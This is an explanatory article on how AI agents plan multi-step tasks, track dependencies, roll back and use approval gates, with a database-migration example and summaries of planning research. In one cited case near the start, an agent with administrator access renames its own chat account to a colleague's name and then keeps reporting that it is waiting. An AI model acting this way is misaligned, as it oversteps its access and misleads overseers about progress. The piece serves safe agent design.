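# Multi-step planning in AI agents, with rollback, dependency tracking and approval gates

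## What do planning, rollback and approval gates do for an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The action may be a shell command, a database query, an email or a payment. A long task can take hundreds of actions, and some have consequences that can't be undone. Engineers add three mechanisms around the model to manage this. A plan with recorded dependencies lists the task's steps and which other steps each one depends on. Rollback returns the agent, or the files and databases it works on, to an earlier saved state. An approval gate holds an action until a fixed rule, another model or a person allows it.

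Checkpoints and compensating actions come from dependable computing, a field that predates language models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways agents make the field's problems harder. A model writes each request afresh, so a retry may differ from the original and a server may treat it as a new request. An agent's state includes beliefs, which can be false even when they are stored correctly. Agents also act on outside services, and restoring local state does not undo those actions.

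### The agent loop

Every agent runs on a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a context from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history so far. The model reads the context and writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action. If it writes a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output (the observation) to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call.

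Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, gives a small example in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests two files, the code and its tests. Next, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. In its last turn, it reports the fix in a plain sentence.

The model never accesses files directly. It requests each action through a call to the harness, which can run the call, block it or refer it to a person. Every gate operates at this point, between the request and the action. When the harness blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking a call therefore prevents that action but does not change what the model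 is trying to achieve.

The harness has limits of its own. Codex gives the model a description of a sandbox, which restricts file and network access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from outside have to enforce their own guardrails. The model can also read only so much text at once, so when the conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be working from a summary of its early decisions.

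The full record of a run is its trajectory, which Wang and colleagues define as the alternating sequence of states, actions and observations from start to end. In one of their examples, from a simulated software company, an agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to a different colleague, and waits. For its remaining 81 turns it reports that it is still waiting. The run contains 98 agent actions over 22 minutes, and the damage came from the only two that changed anything outside the agent, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person.

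### Moving a customer table

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer table to a new database. The work has eight steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Needs | What takes it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | Reads the old table's structure | nothing | Nothing to take back |
| S2 | Creates the new table | S1 | Restoring the new database |
| S3 | Copies the rows | S2 | Restoring the new database |
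| S4 | Compares the tables | S3 | Nothing to take back |
| S5 | Drafts a notice to customers | nothing | Restoring the draft |
| S6 | Switches the application over | S4 | Switching back, plus moving any data written since |
| S7 | Sends the notice | S5, S6 | A correction, at best |
| S8 | Deletes the old table | S4, S6 | A backup, if one exists |

S5 doesn't depend on any other step, so the agent can draft the notice while the rows are still copying. S8 has to wait for S4 because the old table is the only copy anyone can trust until the comparison is done. S8 also has to wait for S6 because the live application reads from the old table until the switch. S7 and S8 do not depend on each other, so they can run in either order.

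The last column of the table sorts actions into three classes. Restoring a saved state fully reverses S2 and S3, which touch only the new database. Other actions change things the harness cannot restore, and only a further action can offset them. For example, a refund offsets a payment by returning the money, but both entries stay on the books. A chain of steps that each have such an offsetting action is called a saga, an idea from database research of the 1980s. Actions in the third class cannot be undone at all. If the notice in S7 showed one customer's address to another, a correction would not make the reader forget it.

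The same command can fall into different classes. S8 is final unless the company keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, which makes it restorable. S6 changes class over time. For the first few seconds, the harness can put back the old configuration. Once customers have saved orders in the new database, switching back leaves those orders behind, and somebody has to move them to the old one.

Only a small share of agents' actions cannot be undone by restoring an earlier state. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public API, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. Its example is an email to a customer, so the figure probably includes actions that a follow-up could partly offset. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human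 approval. These figures are rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call separately and could not always distinguish a real action from a simulated one. Still, 0.8% is not negligible over a long run, since it averages eight irreversible actions per thousand calls, though these surely cluster in certain kinds of work.

### Fault, error and failure

Fault, error and failure have separate meanings here, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service.

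In the database move, suppose the agent overlooks in S1 that some customers have accented letters in their names, and in S2 it creates a column that cannot hold them. The oversight is the fault. After S3 the new table contains 400 damaged names, which is an error, but no customer has noticed anything yet. The failure comes after S6, when the application starts printing the damaged names on invoices. Many errors never cause a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues stress, and S4 is meant to catch this one before it does, while recovery is still easy.

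### Why length matters

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, then all n steps succeed with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, an eight-step task succeeds 92% of the time. But copying and checking a large table may take dozens of tool calls, and a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. Raising p to 0.999 increases that to 90%.

Solving the formula for length gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen overall success rate s, which is ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that short tests understate progress, since a gain of less than one percentage point per step looks trivial on a single question but multiplies the feasible length by ten.

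The formula makes strong assumptions. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states two in its proof: steps fail independently, and the result is right if and only if every step is right. Using a single value of p also assumes that every step is equally hard and that the agent gets neither better nor worse as it goes. The formula doesn't account for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes.

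Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, put the formula to a direct test. They generated artificial business services in which an agent works through chains of up to 20 subtasks, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request, and ran 19 models five times on every task. Each subtask also exists as a separate task, so multiplying the separate pass rates gives the prediction for the chain. For chains of two, prediction and result agreed at about 84%. For chains of 20 the product came to 41.4%, and the models actually passed 74.4%. (Those figures leave out two of the eleven full-length test worlds, in which no model ever completed the 20-step chain. With them included the pass rate is 60.9%.)

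Part of that gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so an agent can fail any other step without losing marks. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to clustering, meaning that a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a given world tends to succeed at the later ones. They do not separate the two effects, so 33 points is best read as an upper limit on how much clustering raises the result. Dependence between steps can also lower the result. Wang and colleagues point to an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history.

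For these reasons Wang and colleagues treat p^n only as a baseline and add a small model that includes recovery. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. With q at 0.03, b at 0.05 and no recovery, a run has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. Raising r to 0.25 increases that to about 60%, while halving q and leaving r at zero increases it only to about 30%. The values are invented for illustration, but they show how much repairing mistakes can help a long run, even if the agent makes no fewer of them.

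### Where each mechanism acts

Planning mostly affects q. It sets the order of work, and an agent that has written down that S8 needs S4 is less likely to delete the old table before comparing it with the new one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner breaks the task into a dependency graph and one or more executors carry out the steps. The graph is a diagram without loops whose arrows run from each step to the steps that need it. Steps that are too small create needless coordination, and executors fail at steps that are too large. The graph also doesn't show how well a step was done, so if the agent runs S4 carelessly and reports a match, S6 becomes available just as it would after a careful comparison.

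Rollback deals with damage already done, so it affects r. When S4 reveals the 400 damaged names, the harness can restore the state before S2, the agent can choose a better column type, and S2 to S4 can run again. The draft notice from S5 is kept because it didn't depend on the table. But rollback works only if something detects the damage and the checkpoint covers it. If the damaged names are discovered after S7, the harness can restore the database but can't unsend the emails. In the chat example, restoring the agent's own state would have left the account renamed.

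Approval gates address damage that hasn't happened yet (b). Huang and Zhou's version first blocks actions that are forbidden outright, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends the rest to a person. They sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much harm they would do. In the database move, S1 to S5 would run without approval, while S6, S7 and S8 would need a person's approval. They warn that people start to approve by reflex if they are asked about everything, but that irreversible damage gets through if they are asked too rarely. Checking that a command is well formed and that the account has permission to run it isn't enough, because an irreversible mistake can pass both checks. Agents have destroyed companies' data with deletions as ordinary as S8.

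A gate doesn't repair errors, though. If b falls from 0.05 to 0.01 in the model above and r stays at zero, the chance of surviving 100 steps rises from about 0.1 to about 0.5, but the chance of ending clean stays at about 0.05. Most of the runs that the gate saves still contain an uncorrected error at the end.

The mechanisms also depend on one another. Running S2 and S3 without approval is sensible only if a checkpoint from before S2 exists. The dependency graph alone allows S8 to start as soon as S6 finishes, before any customer has had time to complain about an invoice. Keeping the old table for another week requires either an extra step in the plan or a person at the approval gate who thinks to reject S8.

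## How does an agent divide a task into steps?

An agent has to work out the eight steps of the database move itself. How it divides the task affects everything that follows, because a harness can only check or undo steps the agent has defined. Four methods have shaped current practice, and they differ mainly in when the model divides the task. Agents still use these methods, but the early experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, so their scores are out of date.

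### Choosing one step at a time

The simplest method has no separate plan. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) keeps the ordinary agent loop of actions and observations but has the model write down its reasoning between actions. It expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all texts and each item from L is a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but the harness adds it to the context, so it can influence the next choice.

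In the database move, the agent might read the old table, write that some names contain accented letters, and then create a column that can hold them. Any plan it has consists of remarks like this one, scattered through the context.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Their model answered 27.4% correctly with ReAct, 25.7% with actions alone and 29.4% with reasoning alone. They sorted samples of the failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors made up a larger share of the failures with ReAct (47% against 16%), and the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

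*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test task, and finds no benefit from mixing reasoning with action. Current agents usually work without such examples, so this finding casts more doubt on ReAct's old scores than on its loop of reasoning and action.

### Writing the whole plan first

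In plan-and-execute, a planner writes the full list of steps and an executor carries them out. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a strict version with three parts. A planner writes every step before any tool runs, using placeholders such as #E1 for results that don't exist yet. Workers run the tools and fill in the placeholders. A solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. For the database move, #E1 would stand for the old table's structure, and S2 would be "create a table with structure #E1".

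This greatly reduces how much text the model reads. In a step-by-step loop, the model rereads the whole history at every step. If the fixed instructions take B tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and each of k steps adds a tokens, the model reads about kB + ak(k − 1)/2 tokens. With ReWOO it reads about 2B + ak. For B = 1,000 and a = 200, a ten-step task takes 19,000 tokens in the loop and 4,000 with ReWOO, and a 100-step task takes 1,090,000 in the loop and 22,000 with ReWOO. The difference in price is smaller because providers now discount text repeated from an earlier call.

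ReWOO plans its steps without looking at their results. Across six benchmarks with GPT-3.5, it used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct, and average accuracy rose from about 58% to 61%. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures of each method and found faulty reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. After a tool failed, ReAct often switched to a second tool, then back to the first, until it ran out of context space.

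A fixed plan can also fail when it depends on information the planner doesn't have yet. One ReWOO plan was to search for a person and then extract their age from the results, but the results didn't include an age. In a household game, the task was to find a vase and put it in a safe. The room had dozens of shelves, drawers and cabinets, and a planner that can't look around has to list every place the vase might be. In the database move, a fixed plan that runs S6 after S4 will switch the application over even if S4 reports 400 damaged names, unless the planner added a condition.

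### Splitting a step only when it fails

It is hard to know in advance which steps will be difficult. An agent looking for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen may find one immediately or have to open every cupboard. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, therefore plan only after a failure:

1. An executor attempts the whole task, working one step at a time as in ReAct.
2. If it reports success, the algorithm stops.
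3. If it doesn't, a planner splits the task into a few subtasks, typically three to five, and joins them with AND or OR.
4. The algorithm treats each subtask in the same way, down to a fixed depth.

Subtasks joined by AND must all succeed, in order. If they are joined by OR, one success is enough, so an agent searching for a mug looks in the cabinet only if the mug wasn't on the countertop.

With GPT-3.5, ReAct and a fixed plan each completed 43.3% of tasks in the household game ALFWorld, and ADaPT completed 28 percentage points more. In a simulated online shop, the fixed plan completed 17% of tasks, ReAct 32% and ADaPT 44%.

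The method depends on the executor's own report of success. Prasad and colleagues found that these reports closely matched the true outcome, but a game gives clearer feedback than a database. If an executor copies 400 damaged names and reports success, the task is never split. Attempting the whole task first is also risky outside a game, because an agent that fails halfway through the database move may already have switched the application over. The approach suits S1 to S5, where the harness can restore the earlier state after a failed attempt.

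### Minimal steps with a vote on each

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the task as finely as possible from the start. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, makes a fresh model call for each move. The call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position.

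MAKER samples several answers for each move and accepts one once it leads every other answer by k votes. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these tend to come from confused reasoning. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p, and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

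1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance of completing s moves is this number to the power s. With p = 0.99 and no voting, a million moves in a row is hopeless. With k = 3 the chance is about 34%, and with k = 4 it is about 99%.

The lead in votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. This holds only if each call makes a single move. If a call makes m moves, all of them must be right for its vote to count, which multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the chance that a single move is right. At p = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and roughly 23,000 for 1,000 moves.

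The real run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, with k = 3, and finished without error. One move took 18 rounds of voting. This is a striking result about carrying out instructions, but it is little evidence about planning, because the puzzle defines the steps and the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues leave automatic decomposition largely to future work, apart from early experiments on multiplying large numbers.

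Voting also requires that the calls make different mistakes. If every call overlooks the accented letters in S1, voting won't catch the error. The calls must vote on proposed actions, before the agent carries any of them out, because it can't take back a customer notice it has already sent.

### Task lists and planning modes

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex mix these approaches by working one step at a time while keeping a written plan. The model uses a tool to write a task list, which serves mostly as a reminder. It marks each item as pending, in progress or completed, and changes the list when it learns something new. It can also save a longer plan as a file, which remains available after the harness shortens the conversation.

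These agents also offer a planning mode, in which the agent can read files and ask questions but can't change anything until the user approves its plan. In the database move, it would read the old table's structure before proposing the remaining steps. The user might notice that the plan deletes the old table on the same day as the switch and ask for a week's delay. Mistakes are easier to fix before the work starts, provided the user reads the plan closely enough to catch them. But the step "delete the old table" doesn't show which database the eventual command will run on, so S8 still needs its own gate.

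Other systems separate listing the steps from ordering them. *Agentic Lybic* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for desktop computers that first lists every subtask, aiming only for completeness, and then arranges them in a dependency graph. When something goes wrong, it can adjust the details of a subtask, reorder the subtasks, or divide the whole task again.

### Does explicit planning help?

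How an agent divides a task depends on the task and on how the system uses the plan. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared six methods using GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, programming, writing and question answering. Plan-and-execute with a dependency graph had the highest average score, at 69.4, against 67.3 for ReAct and 65.7 for step-by-step reasoning in a single call. But it used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods, and it scored slightly lower than single-call reasoning on mathematics.

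They then built a system that chooses among the methods. One model call picks a method for the problem, the method runs, and another call rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system switches to another method, up to three times, moving from a direct answer toward explicit planning. On a programming test it scored 88.6% with 846 tokens per problem. Starting from a random method gave 87.2% with 2,782 tokens, and leaving out the confidence check gave 86.0%. Across the benchmarks, about 85% of final answers came from methods that need only one call. Elaborate planning rarely helped enough on these problems to justify the extra tokens, though none of the problems involved actions with lasting effects.

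Liu and colleagues also varied the sizes of the planning and executing models separately. A larger executor improved mathematics scores more than a larger planner did. So a team with one strong model and one weak one should probably use the strong one for execution, at least when the plan is simple.

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Task-Decoupled Planning, which aims to limit the long history that an agent carries from one subtask to the next. A supervisor divides the task into a dependency graph of subtasks. For each subtask, a planner and an executor see only its description, the results it depends on, and their own work on it so far. If something goes wrong, they replan only that subtask. After each batch of subtasks, the system checks whether the rest of the graph still makes sense. In one example, the agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the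 planned date, so it looks for other transport within that subtask while the hotel search continues unaffected.

The comparison included ReAct and Plan-and-Act, which writes a global plan and revises it as results come in. ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory that awards points for partial progress.

| Model and test | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | Task-Decoupled Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, HotpotQA (% correct) | 72 | 57 | 73 |
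| DeepSeek-V3.2, ScienceWorld (points) | 58.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (% correct) | 73 | 48 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, ScienceWorld (points) | 50.6 | 49.7 | 53.2 |

Plan-and-Act does worse than ReAct in every row, and Task-Decoupled Planning does about as well. Each test had only 100 tasks, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. On a third test, planning travel under a budget and other constraints, no method produced a fully acceptable plan more than 2.5% of the time.

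The new method's two clearer advantages are that it wrote 70% to 82% fewer tokens than Plan-and-Act and gave fewer wrong answers on HotpotQA. Based on the reported rates with DeepSeek-V3.2, it answered about 85 of the 100 questions and got 12 wrong, while ReAct answered 98 and got 26 wrong. For an agent that moves customer data, stopping without an answer is usually better than finishing with a wrong one.

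Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that keeping written search notes did not improve overall accuracy for most of the models that used them. They gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 small planning questions. In one condition, the model worked inside a coding agent and kept four files listing the states still to explore, the states already visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers. Seven of the eight models that could run this setup were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

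Their statistical analysis suggests an explanation by separating two abilities. The first is judging a single action, such as whether it is possible now and what state it leads to. The second is judging what can be reached at all and which intermediate states every route must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly changed the second. In the best-fitting statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of a term for each ability, so strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other. All the AI models in these comparisons are well behind the current frontier, and a stronger model may need less help from an explicit plan, or make better use of one.

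### Can language models plan?

An older dispute about whether language models can plan at all mostly concerns classical planning. A classical planning problem has a formal description, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), that lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and a simple program can check any proposed plan exactly.

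Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that models can neither produce reliable plans nor check their own. Models can still supply candidate plans and rough knowledge, so the paper pairs them with an external checker and relies on it for any guarantee that a plan is correct. The model proposes a plan, the checker tests it against a formal description of the domain, and the model tries again if the plan fails.

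Earlier language models planned poorly, but some newer ones can rival conventional planning programs. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares the two on 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some tasks involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

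To test whether the models relied on recognising words from similar puzzles in their training data, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. The number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231, while GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from their structure. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never identified, so recall can't explain most of its performance.

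The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for classical problems, but the case for an external checker holds up better. Gemini found no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on a checking program to tell valid plans from invalid ones. Conventional planners also need far less computation, often finishing in seconds on one processor core, and they are still clearly better when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

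When a model is paired with a conventional planner, the main difficulty becomes translating the task into the planner's formal language. In *SokoBench* (2026), models wrote a formal description of each Sokoban puzzle, a parser checked the description, and a planner solved the puzzle. This was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone, even though people had already written and verified the rules of the game. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating video game testers' informal goals into formal ones. All exceeded 92% correctness, and the best reached 96%. The remaining errors matter because a planner given a mistranslated goal will still produce a valid plan for that goal.

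For most agent work, nobody has written the formal description. A checker could confirm that S8 comes after S4, but to confirm that deleting the old table is safe, it would need a model of the company's data, software and customers. The newest results show that models can find long sequences of actions when they have complete and correct rules, but in the database move, the agent has to discover many of the rules as it goes.

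### How plans go wrong

Omitted steps are hard to notice because the remaining plan still runs. If the planner forgets S4, the copy, the switch and the deletion can all succeed, and the task list shows every item as completed. To guard against this, Li and colleagues instruct the supervisor to cover every essential step and include the final action. That doesn't guarantee completeness, and a stronger check is to compare the plan with a list of required steps that someone else wrote.

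A step can also be too large to check. "Migrate the customer data" might cover S1 to S6, and its only visible result would be a working application. The 400 damaged names would be one detail among dozens of tool calls. Splitting the step lets the harness compare the tables before the switch. MAKER's cost argument also applies here. Voting on long answers is expensive because two of them rarely match in every detail, even when both are mostly right.

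Committing to a plan early causes problems when the plan depends on facts the agent doesn't have yet. The missing age and the hidden vase are small examples. In the database move, an agent that chooses a column type before running S1 is guessing at the table's contents, and S2 to S4 all depend on that guess. The usual fix is to read first and keep the later steps vague until the results are in, as planning modes do. ADaPT's planner writes short, abstract plans for the same reason.

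Finally, information can be lost or distorted when a subtask is handed over. Task-Decoupled Planning saves tokens by hiding most of the history from the executor, so anything the supervisor leaves out of the description is lost. If the description of S4 is only "compare the tables", the executor may count the rows, find that the totals match, and report success. The description needs to state that every name must match character for character. ReWOO avoids paraphrase by pasting tool results directly into later steps, but this passes on wrong results too. In MAKER, each answer must include the position that the next call will start from, so the vote on answers also covers the handover.

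## How does an agent track which steps depend on which?

When S4 reveals 400 damaged names, the agent has to work out which earlier results it can keep. It can start with the dependency graph, where each node is a step and arrows run from each step to the steps that depend on it.

```
S1 --> S2 --> S3 --> S4 --> S6 --> S8
                            |
                            +----> S7
                                   ^
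S5 --------------------------------+
```

The drawing leaves out one arrow, from S4 to S8. That arrow doesn't change the order here, since S4 already precedes S8 by way of S6. But if the agent later moved the switch ahead of the comparison, the arrow would still make the deletion wait for S4.

### Order, timing and invalid results

A valid order is any sequence in which every step comes after the steps it needs. The database move has 13 valid orders. S1, S2, S3, S4 and S6 must run in that order, S7 and S8 can follow in either order, and S5 can run at any point before S7.

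The graph also limits how fast the work can go. If step v takes d(v) minutes and the harness starts every step as soon as it can, v finishes at time

f(v) = d(v) + max f(u),

where u ranges over the steps that v needs, and the maximum is zero if there are none. The largest f(v) is the length of the longest chain, and parallel work can't beat it. Suppose S1 to S8 take 2, 1, 60, 30, 20, 5, 10 and 1 minutes. One after another, they take 129 minutes. The longest chain is S1, S2, S3, S4, S6, S7, which takes 108. Running steps in parallel therefore saves at most 21 minutes, nearly all of it by drafting the notice while other steps run.

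If S1 proves wrong, the agent follows the arrows forward and marks every step it reaches (S2, S3, S4, S6, S7 and S8) as invalid. S5 stays valid. To find the possible causes of a failure, the agent follows the arrows backward. If the comparison fails, the cause is in S1 to S4, not S5, as long as no arrow is missing. Marking a step invalid means the agent can't rely on its result, but it doesn't undo the step's effects.

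### Four kinds of dependency

An arrow can stand for several different relations between steps.

| Kind | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | One step's output is another's input | S2 uses the structure that S1 read |
| Precondition | One step creates a condition that another requires | S7 announces the switch, so S6 must have happened |
| Shared resource | Two steps use the same thing, and at least one changes it | S7 and S8, if the mailing program reads addresses from the old table |
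| Recovery | One step destroys what undoing another requires | S8 deletes the table that the agent would switch back to after S6 |

Data links are the easiest to find because they appear in the text of the plan, but they are the least informative about S8, the deletion. Its only input is the old table's name, which the agent knows from the start. In a graph made only of data links, S8 has no incoming arrows, so a harness could run S8 alongside S1.

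Preconditions correctly place S8 after S4 and S6, but they still let it start as soon as S6 finishes. The recovery link requires S8 to wait until nobody expects to undo S6. The plan can express this with an extra step before S8, "confirm the switch", which finishes only after an agreed period without problems.

S6 causes a similar problem for earlier steps. Before the switch, the agent can undo S2 and S3 by restoring the new database. After the switch, restoring it would also delete every order customers have placed there.

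### Ideas from robot planning

Researchers worked on these problems long before language models. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. For each action, the robot's planner stored the facts the action requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false.

In one example, a robot in room R1 has to fetch a box from R2. It plans to go through the door and then push the box back. The push requires the robot and the box to be in R2 and the door to connect the rooms. Going through the door puts the robot in R2, and the other two facts were true at the start. A triangle table records where the required facts come from for every action in a plan. It has a column for each action, listing the facts that the action adds and how long they last, and one more column for facts that the plan takes from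 the starting state.

For any step i, the table gives the facts that steps i to n require but don't supply themselves. Fikes and colleagues call this set a kernel. If the i-th kernel is true, the plan can continue from step i. The monitoring program, PLANEX, tests the kernels from last to first and carries out the step for the first true one. If the goal already holds, it stops, and if no kernel is true, it asks for a new plan. The robot therefore skips the walk if it is already in R2, and repeats a push that didn't work.

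The same check would help an agent that crashes during the database move. To resume at S6, it needs to confirm that the tables match, that the draft exists and that the old table is still there. It doesn't have to trust a log entry that marks S3 as finished. But PLANEX relied on the robot's internal model of the world, so a false fact in the model could make a kernel look true.

Partial-order planning, developed mainly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, orders steps only when there is a reason to. The reason is often a causal link, a record that step A makes a fact p true for step B. A third step is a threat if it could make p false between A and B. The planner removes the threat by placing that step before A or after B.

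S4 establishes that the tables match, and S6 relies on this. The live application, which is outside the plan, is a threat because it keeps writing to the old table. If a customer changes address between S4 and S6, the tables no longer match. The company can block changes for those few minutes, or the agent can copy the late ones across. Recovery dependencies also fit this scheme. "Switch back" relies on the old table existing, and S8 makes that false. An ordinary planner misses this because "switch back" isn't a step in the plan. If the agent adds it as a possible step, S8 becomes a threat and has to come after it.

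Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) applied similar bookkeeping to beliefs. The program stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when none of those reasons holds any longer. This is more precise than invalidating everything downstream of a failed reason, because a belief with another, independent reason can stay.

A decision can also depend on the absence of evidence. The agent may have chosen its column type because S1 showed no accented letters. When it finds the damaged names in S4, that reason no longer holds, so the choice of column type is no longer justified. Cordon, a recovery system for agents, likewise records how results derive from one another.

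### Graphs written by language models

A harness can read a dependency graph directly from placeholders like those in ReWOO's plans. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMCompiler, a system that does this. For example, to find how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's, its planner writes two searches and a calculation that refers to both results. A simple program, not a model, starts each task once its inputs are ready and inserts the results into later tasks. The program can start the first tasks while the planner is still writing the rest. On questions involving slow calculations, this early start cut the average time from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds.

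LLMCompiler was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct on questions comparing two people or things, and 3.7 times as fast on film recommendations that need eight separate searches. The second speedup was less than eightfold because writing the plan and the final answer, which took 3.5 of the 5.5 seconds, can't run in parallel. LLMCompiler's accuracy was almost the same as ReAct's on the first test (62.0% against 62.5%) and higher on the second (77.1% against 72.5%), even though ReAct had extra instructions not to loop or stop early.

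Without those instructions, ReAct answered before completing all eight film searches about 85% of the time, while LLMCompiler completed all eight in 99% of cases. So a written list of tasks can improve completeness as well as speed.

Kim and colleagues also checked for errors in the dependency graphs. They ran 113 questions with dependent steps three times each and found 36 wrong answers. The planner caused three of these, for example by making a task refer to the wrong earlier result. That rate, under 1% of runs, is encouraging, but the questions contained only data links, and the tools only searched and calculated.

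*GAP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model itself to write the dependency graph. The model, which has three billion parameters, learned first from about 7,000 examples generated by GPT-4o and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. It lists its searches and, for each one, the searches that must come first. The harness then groups the searches into levels. The first level contains searches that don't depend on any others, and each later level contains searches that depend only on earlier levels. All the searches in a level run at once.

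The harness waits for a whole level to finish before it starts the next, which can waste time. In the database move, S1 and S5 would share the first level, so S2 would wait for the 20-minute draft. With the durations above, the job would take 126 minutes, compared with 108 if each step started as soon as its own inputs were ready.

On HotpotQA, GAP took 168 seconds per batch of questions, compared with 248 for AFM-RL-3B, a sequential model built on the same base. GAP's accuracy was 0.9 points higher on average across four sets of multi-step questions. The paper gives two different HotpotQA scores for GAP, 42.5% and 36.7%, so such a small lead is weak evidence that GAP is more accurate. Wu and colleagues report no ablation (a test with one part of the system removed), so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the graph and how much from the training.

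LLMCompiler and GAP have no separate record of preconditions. *HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds one. Some tools return nothing that another tool can use but still change the state of the environment. A login, for example, opens a session that later calls require. Zhai and colleagues began with an expert-checked map of which tools' outputs fit which other tools' inputs. GPT-4o then searched the tools' documentation for conditions and effects, and people checked the links it proposed. The result is a hypergraph, in which one arrow can join a set of inputs to a set of outputs, because a tool runs only when all its required inputs are available.

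The planner uses the relevant part of this map to divide the task into a graph of subtasks. When a subtask is ready, the system picks a tool that could finish it and lists the inputs that tool still lacks. It adds tools that supply those inputs, then repeats the process for the added tools until nothing is missing. After running the subtask, it checks that the expected output or effect exists, because a successful call doesn't prove that. It then updates the rest of the graph. HyperAgent runs one subtask at a time, so it can't save time by running branches in parallel.

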